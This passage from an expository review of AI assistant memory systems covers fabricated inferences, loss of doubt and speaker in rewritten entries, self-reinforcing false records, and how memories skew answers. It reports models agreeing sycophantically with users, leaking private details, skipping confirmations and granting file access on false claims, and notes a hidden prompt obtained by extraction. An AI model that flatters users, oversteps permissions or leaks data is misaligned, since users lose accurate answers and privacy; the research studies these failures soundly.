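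Sun and colleagues suggest that models differ in how strictly they label claims. If two models wrote the same ten claims, four of which went beyond the evidence, a strict model might flag six and a lenient one only one. They also suggest that strict models may be more careful when they write, which would explain why the correlation is negative rather than zero.

Each model is about equally strict across its own reports, so differences between those reports are somewhat informative. The test was whether a model's self-reported rate could identify the responses that the judge placed in the worse half of that model's output. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen worse response has a higher self-reported rate than a randomly chosen better one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Scores ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus, and eight of the twelve models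 scored 0.75 or above. A developer could use these reports to select a model's most doubtful responses for review, with a separate cut-off for each model.

The paper describes this as a model ranking its own claims, but the test ranked whole responses. A model could score well partly by detecting that descriptions of apartments contain more guesswork than gift suggestions do. A memory system has to judge one entry at a time, but the study could not compare labels claim by claim because the model and the judge had extracted different claims.

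### From writing to storing

MirageBench's main rates measure what models write when someone asks for personalised text, not what a product would save. A model asked to describe an apartment it has never seen has to invent details, and the request invites it to do so. The scoring also treats claims as fabricated when the request itself implies them. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary, for example, "the user is planning a weekend trip" counts as fabricated unless one of the three facts mentions travel. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the rates an upper bound for such tasks.

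The models did far better when asked to list what they could infer from the three facts, marking each item as stated or inferred and explaining why. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these items incorrect. Incorrect and unsupported claims differ somewhat, so the comparison with 41.6% is loose. But memory extraction is more like making this list than writing a dating profile. In the ChatGPT data, too, GPT-4o rated only 9% of saved memories as weakly supported or unsupported, though those users had told ChatGPT much more than three facts.

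Invented text can still reach the store indirectly. If an assistant invents the claim that the user "mentored junior colleagues" for a recommendation letter, an extractor that accepts facts from assistant messages could save it.

In a small pilot that measured storage directly, twelve models each updated a structured memory of a user over eight rounds of conversation. The memory had separate fields for preferences, personality traits, demographics and predictions. GPT-5.5 stored an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth, while GPT-5.4-nano's average rose from 14.5 to 15. The number of inferred attributes grew close to linearly for nine of the twelve models.

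The totals are weak evidence about real products. The pilot used two invented users, the fields for traits and predictions encouraged inferences, and the prompt told models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The totals also include reasonable inferences, whose number should grow as the user says more.

The handling of contradictions is more worrying, because the prompt allowed models to delete contradicted entries, yet Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference for this reason. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun" in the seventh. However, that remark conflicts with the entry only by implication, and the prompt required a direct contradiction.

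### The case against storing guesses

The argument that a memory system should not store unsupported inferences can be set out as follows:

1. A later model will treat a stored entry as a fact about the user.
2. An unsupported inference is too unreliable to treat as a fact.
3. Storing it adds nothing that a later model could not work out again from the same evidence.
4. A stored inference is harder to correct than one made afresh.
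5. So a memory system should not store unsupported inferences as facts about the user.

Whether a later model treats an entry as a fact depends partly on how the system stores it. A bare line such as "User has insomnia" does not show that it began as a guess. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* that models also tend to use stored preferences even when they are irrelevant to the request. A label might help. Sun and colleagues propose marking each entry as stated, inferred with a link to its evidence, or generated without evidence, and treating inferences without a link as hypotheses. They did not test this or any other remedy.

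MirageBench counts unsupported inferences as over-inference even when they are true, so it cannot show that such inferences are unreliable. The best evidence about their accuracy comes from researchers who want assistants to infer more.

The claim that storing an inferred trait adds nothing is convincing for stereotypes. If a model guesses that a software engineer has a modern apartment, it can make the same guess next year from the job alone, so saving only the job loses no information about the user. The claim is much weaker for conclusions that took dozens of conversations to reach.

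The pilot is weak evidence about correction, but the premise doesn't depend on it. A model making a fresh guess can use everything the user has said so far, whereas a stored guess reflects only what the model knew when it saved the entry.

Some developers go further than this argument requires. The voice assistant described in *Jarvis* (2026) adds a fact to the user's profile only if the user explicitly presents it as lasting or asks the assistant to save it. A model makes that judgement and must give it a score of at least 0.8. "I usually spend forty dollars" qualifies, but a sixty-dollar limit for one evening is stored only with that evening's task. The rule excludes reasonable inferences as well as guesses. *DyadMem*'s looser extraction rules let a model record habits and long-term goals, with the warning that "one action is not a habit, one emotion is not a personality", and that one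 plan is not a long-term goal.

Sun and colleagues oppose a ban on inference, arguing that since about three-quarters of the claims in their data were not grounded, eliminating over-inference would mean eliminating personalisation. This argument treats every ungrounded claim as over-inference. But about a third of all the claims were reasonable, and their own definition of over-inference excludes reasonable claims. Removing only the stereotypes and fabrications would have left 58% of the claims.

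### The case for inference

*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that most people use chatbots as tools and seldom state their preferences. Someone who asks for help with an email may reveal in it what they like to eat, without telling the assistant directly. An assistant that stored only explicit statements would miss this. Because such clues are scattered over many conversations, the system needs somewhere to collect them.

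One test of this kind of inference used 1,000 simulated users with more than 20,000 preferences, most of them revealed indirectly during other tasks. Each multiple-choice question offered four sensible answers, only one of which suited the user. OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, scored between 37% and 48%, compared with 25% for guessing.

A small model trained to read a user's history in chunks and maintain a readable memory of at most 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, scored 55.2%. The same base model, trained to read the full history of up to 32,000 tokens, scored 53.8%. The short memory was at least as useful as the whole record and took much less compute to read, which counters the claim that storing inferences adds nothing. However, the training rewarded memories that led to suitable answers, whether or not they preserved the source of each belief.

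On the same benchmark, models were right only 48.9% of the time about preferences that fitted a stereotype of the user, 41.6% about neutral ones and 33.0% about preferences that went against the stereotype. So they make the most errors about people who differ from their group. When models had to distinguish the user's preferences from someone else's, their accuracy was only 17.5%. This is a serious problem for a method that learns from emails and translations, which are full of other people's words.

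The benchmark does not measure how often people need an assistant to infer their preferences. Its designers removed any question that a chatbot could answer correctly without the history, so inference helps with every question that remains. It would not help with many real requests, such as how to convert miles to kilometres.

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) moved from simulated chats to records of real social media behaviour in *PersonaMem-v3*. They constructed 200 users from more than a million events on Meta's platforms, pooled and resampled so that nobody could trace them to a person. Only about 5% of the signals were explicit, such as likes and comments. The rest were implicit, such as lingering on a post or scrolling past it. The proportion must be different in a chat, where people write whole sentences about what they want.

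The researchers' method for building user profiles requires a lot of evidence. A model first proposes up to three preferences for an event, and the researchers expect many of these to be wrong. Each explicit event that supports a preference then adds one point, and each implicit one adds half a point. A long-term preference needs a minimum initial confidence, plus 20 points if the evidence is explicit or 50 if it is implicit (which would take 100 events). A short-term interest needs only 3 points.

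Private traits have further requirements. A medical concern, for example, requires evidence of active management, not just curiosity, so Dana's questions about sleep would not qualify. The researchers tuned the thresholds to this dataset and used them to write the benchmark's answer key, not to run a product.

The two sides disagree about traits that a user has never stated but that the evidence supports. *Jarvis*'s rule would exclude these traits, whereas *PersonaMem-v3* keeps them. Neither side would store Dana's love of wine, and *PersonaMem-v2* explicitly rejects memories that rest on demographic stereotypes.

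*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that watches what people do on their computers and stores its conclusions as propositions. Each proposition has a confidence score, a link to the supporting observations and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system assigns a confidence of 1.0 to "User is invited to friend's wedding" and 0.4 to the conclusion that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. It revises both as new observations arrive.

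In a test on their own email, 18 participants judged 76% of the propositions accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. That is encouraging, but about a quarter of the stored propositions were wrong, so a later model would have to take the confidence scores into account. MirageBench gives a reason for caution about those scores. If models differ in how strictly they judge their own claims, a confidence of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another, and a system that changes models would need to recalibrate.

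### A lucky guess and a well-supported secret

In the earlier case, Dana really does have insomnia, and the assistant stored this after her two questions. A training method that rewarded only correct answers would reward that memory. But MirageBench's judge would give no credit for the match with her real profile, because an assistant cannot see that profile when it guesses.

The disagreement is easier to settle for a general practice than for one entry. If 100 people ask Dana's two questions and 15 of them have insomnia, an assistant that stores the diagnosis every time will be right about 15 people and wrong about 85. If 85 of them had insomnia, the entry would be a reasonable guess, and calling it unsupported would be odd. So the objection to a lucky guess depends on how strongly the evidence predicts the trait, which MirageBench's four classes do not measure.

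When the evidence for an inference fits in one line, it is better to store the evidence than the inference, even if the inference is probably right. If the assistant saves the two questions with their date, a later model can still draw the inference, and can also consider whatever Dana has said since. The case for storing the inference itself is stronger when the evidence is too long to reread each time.

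Suppose that over the winter Dana asks how long before bed she should take her sleeping tablets, what to bring to her first appointment at a sleep clinic, and how to explain the appointments to her manager. She never says that she has a sleep disorder, but her questions are good evidence that she is being treated for a sleep problem. The argument against storing guesses doesn't apply to this inference, so whether the assistant should keep it depends on whether Dana wants it to.

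Dash and colleagues describe OpenAI's stated policy as saving sensitive information, such as health details, only when the user asks. Yet they found health information in ChatGPT's memories of 35% of participants, some of whom may have asked ChatGPT to save it.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, studied how people react to such inferences. They built a tool that drew inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories and linked each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users judged 215 inferences. On average they were more curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these were wrong or distorted, while others were correct but the users wanted them hidden or saw no reason for the system to have them. Users were also less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences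 than with the chatbot's provider using them. People willing to upload their chat history for a study may be more comfortable with such inferences than most.

Even with an accurate source label, such as "Inferred from three requests this winter," Dana's entry would still be a health record that she never chose to create. The assistant could ask whether she wants it to remember that she is being treated for a sleep problem. If she agreed, the inference would become her own statement. But asking would reveal the assistant's conclusion, which might be unwelcome if someone else could see the screen.

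Leaving the trait out of memory would only partly protect her, because the evidence would remain in her past chats. *PersonaMem-v3* tested whether models could answer ordinary questions without bringing up a sensitive event in the user's life. Gemini 3.5 Flash leaked private information in 36.6% of cases when it had the full history and in 6.5% when it worked from a short memory it had written itself. GPT-5.5 scored about the same on the test either way.

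## How rewriting removes doubt, speaker and date

Even without guessing, an assistant can turn something its user really said into a false entry by losing a little of it each time a model rewrites the entry. In the invented example that follows, Dana says "I might move to Lyon" on 3 November 2026, and her remark becomes a false statement about where she lives.

| Step | Resulting text | What changed |
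|---|---|---|
| Dana's message | "I might move to Lyon" | |
| Extraction | "User is considering a move to Lyon" | The text no longer has a date or her own words |
| Merging, after she asks which districts of Lyon are quiet | "User is planning a move to a quiet district of Lyon" | A possibility has become a plan |
| Summary, months later | "Lives in Lyon" | The plan has become a fact |

No step looks like a serious mistake. "Considering" is a fair paraphrase of "might", and people who ask about quiet districts often plan to move. The model that writes the summary receives an undated plan, which doesn't show whether the move is still to come.

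Developers tune memory systems to use little text, respond quickly and find the right entry. Kwon (2026) points out in *Explicit, Not Longer* that all these goals reward dropping words that do not carry the answer. To answer a later question about where Dana wants to live, for example, the system needs the word "Lyon" but not the word "might".

Kwon tested this by having Claude models compress short notes that each made a claim and then expressed doubt about it in brackets. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to fit eight notes into 25 words, it kept the doubt for 21% of the claims, stored 28% as plain facts and dropped the rest. Doubt survived about 15 percentage points more often when source and certainty had a separate labelled field. These limits are severe, and in an earlier test with looser ones, the strongest model kept every qualification. In a small pilot, a model restored missing doubts to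 8 of 10 notes, but the next round of compression removed them again, so the final memories were no different.

The result of merging depends partly on chance. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that the same records can produce very different memories depending on the order in which a model merges them. It studied lessons agents draw from completed tasks, but the same could happen to facts about a user. If the system merged Dana's remark with her letter to the hotel before she asked about districts, it might infer that she was planning a holiday.

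### A remark about Alice

Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) contains the most detailed tests of how such rewriting affects later decisions. In the main test, a model controls access to a company's files. Each file requires one of four clearance levels (in ascending order, viewer, editor, admin and owner), and the model can grant, deny or escalate a request. Alice is a viewer, but the model's memory contains a claim that she is an admin. Any access it grants her above viewer level is therefore wrong.

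Kwon first looked at what memory systems store when someone mentions Alice's promotion in passing. One message was a complaint about the coffee machine that also included "Alice made admin last Friday, anyway talk soon". Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." LangMem, LangChain's memory tool, stored "Alice was promoted to admin last week." By Kwon's count, both products turned the remark into an unqualified fact in every test, while a control system that saved each message word for word never did.

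That contrast is less striking than it sounds, because the score checks whether the stored text contains a word that marks a source, such as "said" or "user:", and the control system put "user:" in front of every message. The remarks were casual but not doubtful. For example, "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday" contains no hedge to remove. So the test shows that Mem0 and LangMem dropped the speaker, but it is weak evidence that they dropped doubt. Mem0's date is also less informative than it looks, because it is the day of the supposed promotion, not the day someone mentioned it.

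Better evidence about doubt comes from a smaller test of Zep, which stores facts as a network and tries to reconcile them with new information. Zep stored no unqualified fact for any of 12 people when the wording was "probably an admin", but it stored one for 11 of the 12 when the wording was "rumor has it". It also kept the original message in those cases. Mem0 seems to have a similar weakness. In Kwon's *FACTWASH* (2026), a rule-based checker flagged 5 of 8 entries that Mem0 had written from hedged hearsay, although about one in four of the checker's flags is a false alarm.

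How often this happens probably depends on what people talk about. In a labelled collection, Kwon found that the loss of doubt, speaker or similar context accounted for 55% of the faulty entries from conversational hearsay but only 7% of those from business email. These percentages do not show how often a memory system makes the error, because they cover only faulty entries.

### Confident wording and wrong decisions

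Kwon put seven versions of the false claim about Alice directly into the prompt to separate the effect of wording from that of storage. The table shows the percentage of 72 requests that each model wrongly granted.

| Wording of the memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
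| The same, as a user's statement | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, citing a false "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| A user "thinks" she is an admin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that fully accepted that Alice was an admin would score 81%, the maximum possible with this mix of requests. Four of the five models scored within two points of this whenever the wording was confident, whether or not it named a source. Hedged wording cut wrong grants sharply, in most cases to zero.

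All three models that Kwon tested also denied all of Alice's requests when she was an admin but a confidently worded memory described her as a viewer. In a second task, models approved expenses against an inflated budget figure. Adding a source to a confident claim again made no difference. Hedges helped less in this task, and most had no effect on GPT-4o mini.

Some expressions of doubt worked better than others. With "Alice is reportedly an admin", four of the models granted as many requests as with the plain claim. Their written reasoning suggests different causes. GPT-4o mini and Llama never treated "reportedly" as a sign of doubt in the 19 grants that Kwon examined for each. Sonnet raised the problem in 18 of its 19 but still granted access. Across three hearsay phrasings, GPT-5.4, a more capable model, wrongly granted 5% of requests, compared with 27% to 54% for the five models in the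 table. Newer models may therefore be less easily misled.

The problem can arise without an attacker. In another test, someone mentioned early in a conversation that Alice was an admin, and unrelated messages followed. When the same conversation also mentioned that she had lost that role, Mem0 and LangMem updated their entries, and Sonnet did not wrongly grant any of 16 requests. When the correction came in a session that the store never received, Sonnet wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0's entries and 75% with LangMem's.

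Part of the problem is that the memory was out of date, but a label such as "mentioned in a chat on 26 June" would have given the model a reason to check before opening restricted files. LangMem's "last week" doesn't, because without a date it reads the same a year later.

### Warning labels and second sources

Labelling doubtful entries only partly solves this problem. When Kwon added an "unverified" tag to Mem0's entries about Alice, wrong grants fell from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. Kwon suggests that models ignore the tag because the sentence next to it still sounds certain. That is plausible, but the exact wording seems to matter too, because the similar phrase "recorded but never verified" worked almost perfectly in the phrasing test.

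A stronger instruction told the models not to trust the memory and to escalate any decision that depended on it. This eliminated wrong grants in the access test, but the models also escalated every request when the memory was correct, which made the memory useless.

A second source did help. Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory that listed Alice's real clearance, and they decided all 30 requests correctly without escalating any. However, the directory was always right, so the test does not show what happens when both sources are out of date.

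Changing how the system writes entries also helped. When Kwon told the extraction model to keep any hedge or attribution, wrong grants after hedged hearsay fell from 45% to 10%. Confident statements were still recorded as confident and the model still acted on them, so this change doesn't protect against someone who confidently states a falsehood.

All of these scenarios are constructed and small. Kwon mostly ran the models at temperature 0, where they always choose the most likely next word, so the percentages describe these prompts and do not estimate how often real products fail. The gap between confident and hedged wording persisted, however, when Kwon repeated part of the test at a higher temperature.

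### Telling the assistant's words from the user's

A model can also lose track of the speaker by mistaking its own words for the user's. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tests this with a task that psychologists use to study source monitoring in people. The user gives the model either a pair of words to copy or a single word, to which the model must add a second. Later, the model has to identify whether the second word came from the user or from itself. Because the model writes the second word in both cases, it can answer only by working out whether the user had supplied that word first.

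The researchers tested six open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama families. When the question came immediately after each pair, the models recognised their own words every time. They did less well with the user's words, and one small model scored 48%, about the same as guessing. Many of these errors occurred when a model had miscopied the user's word.

The pattern reversed when the models first worked through all the pairs and answered the questions about sources later in the same conversation. They correctly attributed 66.4% of the user's words but only 47.6% of their own. Without feedback on their answers, the gap widened to 76.3% against 38.5%. Most models, with the clear exception of Llama 3.3 70B, could barely tell the two sources apart and tended to credit the user with both.

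Telling the models whether they were right brought both averages to about 57%, but it did not help them all. One Gemma model began to give systematically reversed answers. In the delayed test, the models' confidence did not predict which answers were correct.

Attributing the model's words to the user is the more dangerous error for memory, because it records an assistant's suggestion as the user's statement. It is unclear how often commercial extractors make this error. Ranjan and colleagues tested fairly small models on single words at temperature 0, while an extractor usually reads sentences labeled by speaker.

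### How an entry becomes its own evidence

Suppose the assistant has stored "Lives in Lyon", and Dana asks for ideas for a Sunday walk. The assistant retrieves the entry and replies, "Since you live in Lyon, you could walk along the Saône." Dana is only planning a visit, but she likes the idea and doesn't correct the assistant. An extractor then reads the conversation and saves "User lives in Lyon and enjoys riverside walks". The store now has two entries that record her as living in Lyon, both derived from one remark that included the word "might".

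This self-reinforcement can defeat a rule that requires several mentions before the system trusts a fact, because the assistant supplies the extra mentions itself. Counting only the user's messages would prevent this, unless Dana pasted the assistant's reply into a later chat.

A possible real case of self-reinforcement comes from a personal agent that ran on a modified version of Mem0 for 32 days. Its operator, jamebobob (2026), in *mem0-vigil-recall*, audited all 10,134 stored entries and judged 97.8% of them to be junk. According to a description of the audit on the software site Socket, 808 entries read "User prefers Vim", though nobody in the system used that text editor. It attributes them to something the extraction model had made up. Self-reinforcement would explain the number of entries, but so would repeated mistakes by the extraction model, which was very small for the first 20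 days.

Controlled tests give clearer evidence that a loop can spread an error. Kwon's *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) had models keep a running total, working at each step from their own compressed notes on the previous one. In the longest chains, about seven of eight later steps were wrong after one planted error, and none were wrong without it. The notes had dropped the figures that a model would have needed to find the error.

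Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, tested a longer loop. They invented a company and a figure for it, then stored ten records, nine of which had one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the system picked eight records at random, a model answered a question about the figure, and the system added the model's answer to the store without deleting anything.

The stores rarely ended up with an even mixture of true and false records. Of 220 runs with five models, 173 ended with mostly false records, 39 with mostly true ones and 8 in between. Small differences at the start could decide the outcome. In each of two runs with Gemma 3 27B, seven of the first eight records were false. In one run the model still gave the true figure, and it went on to do so 148 times out of 150. In the other it began with the false figure and never gave the true one.

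Models become more likely to repeat a falsehood as more of the retrieved records contain it. Each false answer therefore makes the next one more likely, and each true answer makes a false one less likely, so early corrections are especially valuable. Chen and colleagues added 15 true answers to a run at different times and counted how often false records still took over.

| When the true answers arrived | Runs in which false records took over |
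|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Spread evenly | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but they ranked in the same order in a larger sample. A filter that admitted only answers matching the majority of records backfired when most records were already false, leaving more than 99% of the stored records false. Marking records with their source helped only if the source was a guide to which records were true. For facts about a user, it often would be, since Dana usually knows better than the assistant where she lives.

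These results don't give a failure rate for real products, because the test had no user who could object and the outcome depended heavily on how the system retrieved records. In stores that began with one false record in ten, false records took over in 53% of runs when the system picked records at random, but in only 3% when it picked them by similarity to the question. Most products search by similarity, so a single false entry may take over much less often in them than in the runs with random retrieval.

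### A simple model of memory drift

Memory drift is the growing gap between the stored picture of a user and what the user has said or what is now true. Its speed depends on how quickly entries go wrong and how quickly someone or something corrects them. Suppose a store always holds N entries, of which W are wrong. Each month a share e of the correct entries becomes wrong, and a share c of the wrong entries is put right. Next month's number of wrong entries is then:

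W(next) = W + e × (N − W) − c × W

The number of wrong memories stops changing when new errors equal corrections. If e is the rate of new error and c the rate of correction, this happens when the wrong share of the store is e / (e + c). Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, prove a related upper bound for agents' memories. If e is instead the highest possible rate of new error and c the lowest possible rate of correction, the long-run wrong share is at most e / (e + c).

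In this example, 2% of correct entries become wrong each month and 8% of wrong entries are corrected. Both rates are invented. A store of 100 correct entries would have 2 wrong ones after the first month. In the second month, 2% of the other 98 would become wrong and 8% of the 2 wrong ones would be corrected, giving 2 + 1.96 − 0.16 = 3.8 wrong entries. The table continues the calculation and shows the effect of changing the rates.

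| New errors per month | Corrections per month | Wrong after 12 months | Wrong in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 14 | 20 |
| 1% | 8% | 8 | 11 |
| 2% | 4% | 17 | 33 |
| 2% | 0% | 22 | 100 |
| 2%, plus 0.1 points for each wrong entry | 8% | 22 | 45 |

The last row adds self-reinforcement, so the rate of new errors rises as wrong entries accumulate. After a year the store looks no worse than one that nobody corrects, but their long-run totals differ greatly. Halving the correction rate also makes little difference in the first year, so a short test could miss the problem.

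There is some evidence for this kind of feedback. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) found that an agent made more errors as the share of its trusted memories that were wrong grew. But nobody seems to have measured the monthly rates for a consumer assistant. The formula also treats all entries alike, although a birthplace is much less likely to go out of date than a travel plan. It does not apply to stores like the one in Chen and colleagues' test, where wrong records can never be removed.

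Corrections may also be less complete than the formula assumes. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent can store a wrong rule, act on it, and later infer the rule again from the record of its actions. Deleting the rule does not delete that record. In simulated household, shopping and science tasks, the study found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account but do not prove it.

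They also built an agent that kept records of its actions but discarded its rules after each task. It succeeded more often than an agent that stored its rules in all nine combinations of model and task. Some of the gain may have come from its ability to choose how to use the records. It could still repeat an old error because the records remained. Similarly, if Dana deleted "Lives in Lyon", the chat in which the assistant suggested a walk "since you live in Lyon" could remain. If the system uses past chats to write its next summary, the false entry could come back.

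## How stored memories change later answers

A false entry does harm only when the system copies it into a model's input for a new request and the model relies on it. A true entry can also do harm if the model uses it where it doesn't apply. For example, an assistant may suggest loud music to a user who loves it but wants something quiet to fall asleep to. Removing every false entry would not prevent this mistake. Most research on how memory affects answers tests how models misuse true entries, so its failure rates are a poor guide to how often provenance contamination leads to wrong answers.

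### What the model receives

The simplest memory system puts the whole list of entries before the request and gives the model both as one text. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common design in deployed assistants. Other systems retrieve only the entries that seem relevant. Either way, the model must decide which entries matter while it writes, and the surrounding text may not help it decide.

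*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a heading that OpenAI placed above users' memories in September 2025. The researchers obtained it with a method for extracting hidden prompts. The heading describes the memories as inferred from past conversations, but also as "factual and contextual knowledge about the user". A guess such as "User has insomnia" therefore reaches the model labelled as factual. In Kwon's access tests, models readily acted on a false claim once it was worded confidently.

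Stored entries also seem to influence answers strongly. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured attention, the weights that set how much each part of a model's input contributes to the next word. After adjusting for length, memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's request. Attention is only a rough guide to what influenced an answer, but Feng and colleagues found a similar effect on word choice. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, irrelevant stored preferences made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more likely, and the answer shifted towards a party.

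A memory entry, whether true or false, can harm an answer in four ways. The examples use Dana's evening.

| Effect | With a true entry | With a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant use: a memory shapes the answer to a request it has no bearing on | Dana asks how secure websites work, and the assistant explains them by talking about moving to Lyon | The explanation addresses her as a father of two |
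| Agreement: the answer favours the user's supposed views over the evidence | She asks if Lyon is expensive, and the assistant plays down the rents because she might move there | She asks for a neutral comparison of suitcases, and the assistant favours Velmora |
| Disclosure in the wrong setting: the answer tells someone something that they should not learn from it | An email to her employer mentions that she might move | An email to her landlord mentions her two children |
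| Carried-over action: an agent does something from an earlier task that is unsafe in the new one | An agent reruns a script from its notes that prints her passwords | An agent skips a confirmation because it stored a one-off permission as a standing rule |

Disclosing an accurate entry is a privacy failure, not provenance contamination. The other three effects can involve contamination even when the stored text is accurate, because the model may give the entry a wider scope or more force than it had.

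### Memories from another part of life

Pulipaka and colleagues built 500 tests, each with a question and 4 to 16 memories of an invented user. In 200 leakage tests, some memories come from a different area of life than the question, and the model should answer without them. In 200 agreement tests, the question needs an objective answer, but the memories record the user's beliefs or self-image. In the other 100, a good answer requires the memories. A model failed a leakage or agreement test if a judge model found clear inappropriate influence from the memories in any of its three answers. The table shows the median failure rates across all 18 models and the results for seven of them, in per cent.

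| Model | Leakage | Agreement | Failure to use a needed memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 59 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 88 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 82 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 88 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 100 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 86 | 100 | 5 |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning version) | 91 | 100 | 12 |
| Median of all 18 | 53 | 98 | 17 |

GPT-4o and Llama failed more than half of the tests that required memory, so they may leak little partly because they make little use of it. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked about as rarely but almost always used the memories it needed, so a model can avoid leaks and still use memory when it should.

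Counting a test as failed after one bad answer in three raises the failure rates. If each answer fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in three answers is 1 − (1 − p)³. A model that fails 53% of the tests could therefore have a failure rate per answer anywhere from 22%, if all tests are equally hard for it, to 53%, if it always gets the same result on the same test.

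The tests are also much harder than ordinary use. The researchers found them with a search program that kept varying the memories and questions and favoured combinations that made models fail. When they gave each question the memories from a different test, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Those random pairings are probably closer to daily life, where most questions are unrelated to most memories.

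In some of the failures, the model attributed the user's traits to another person in the question. This reverses the error with Dana's pasted review, in which the assistant recorded a stranger's children as hers. Here the memory entry is correct, but the model applies it to the wrong person.

Hu and colleagues compared six models with and without memory on 1,700 questions about 20 users. Models lost points for using irrelevant memories, agreeing too readily with the user, and giving overly similar answers to different questions. With memory, their scores were 26% to 61% lower. On questions that had nothing to do with the user, such as how HTTP differs from HTTPS, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and 48.2 with the memory system Mem0.

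The comparison with no memory exaggerates the problem, because a model that has no information about a user can hardly mention their hobbies. Differences between memory systems are more informative. On the same unrelated questions, GPT-4o mini scored 77.6 with a simple search over past text but only 38.0 with MemU, which writes summaries and user profiles. The systems often returned entries even when nothing in the store was relevant, so the model had to ignore them.

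### The right topic in the wrong situation

A memory can be on topic and still not apply to a request. Feng and colleagues gave four models a stored preference and a request, and asked them to decide whether to ignore the preference, let it support a general answer, or let it determine the answer. When the preference should have been ignored, people judged correctly 86% of the time. The models scored between 6% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 38% (DeepSeek-V3), with GPT-5 at 12%, even though they were instructed to judge whether each memory applied.

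The paper concludes that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The evidence is thin, since the paper tested only four models and the smallest had the lowest score on this task.

The researchers also tried having the model consider how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted the preference to apply. For example, someone who wants sleep music with a strong beat would probably mention the beat. This method handled 83% of individual preferences correctly on failures collected from a commercial assistant, compared with 55% for a plain prompt. A simple reminder to check relevance got only 24% right, so telling a model to be careful can make its results worse.

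Newer models still have this problem. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same request and the same stored preference, which is still valid, but the circumstances differ so that the preference should guide the answer in only one. The models first chose among four ready-made replies, then wrote their own. The table gives percentages of pairs.

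| Model | Chose a suitable reply both times | Wrote a suitable reply both times | Used the preference in both written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66 | 9 | 89 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 11 | 84 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58 | 6 | 91 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58 | 18 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58 | 18 | 75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55 | 14 | 81 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54 | 13 | 81 |
| Grok 4.6 | 24 | 4 | 92 |

In one pair, the memory records that the user will drink only hand-poured, single-origin coffee. The user is at a market stall and wants advice on what to buy. In one of the two situations, the user's wristband has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that recommended the urn coffee, but the answer it wrote itself began "Skip the urn" and suggested buying coffee later at another shop.

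The benchmark counts that answer as a failure, but someone who drinks *only* hand-poured coffee might well agree with it. In a separate check of 200 revised pairs, two people agreed 99% of the time on whether the preference applied, which suggests that most situations are clearer than this one. The scoring also leaves out pairs where a reply covered both possibilities without choosing one, though a user might find such a reply helpful.

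A better search for relevant memories would not solve this, because the preference is relevant to the topic in both situations. A relevance filter that Lu and colleagues tested let the preference through both times in 98.6% of pairs. A stricter prompt that distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies raised GPT-6 Astra's success in writing from 18% to 27%.

The tests give each preference without recording when or why the user stated it. An entry that read "Prefers hand-poured coffee when there is a choice" would leave the model less to infer about when the preference applies. But users seldom state every exception, so the model would still have to infer some of them even if the store had perfect source records.

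### Agreeing with the user's supposed views

A sycophantic model tells users what they seem to want to hear. Memory can encourage this by giving the model the user's views to agree with, even when the question is neutral. In the agreement tests, the median model failed 98% of the time, and by the formula above, at least 72% of its individual answers failed. Turning memory off substantially reduced failures but didn't eliminate them, so memory amplifies a tendency that models already have.

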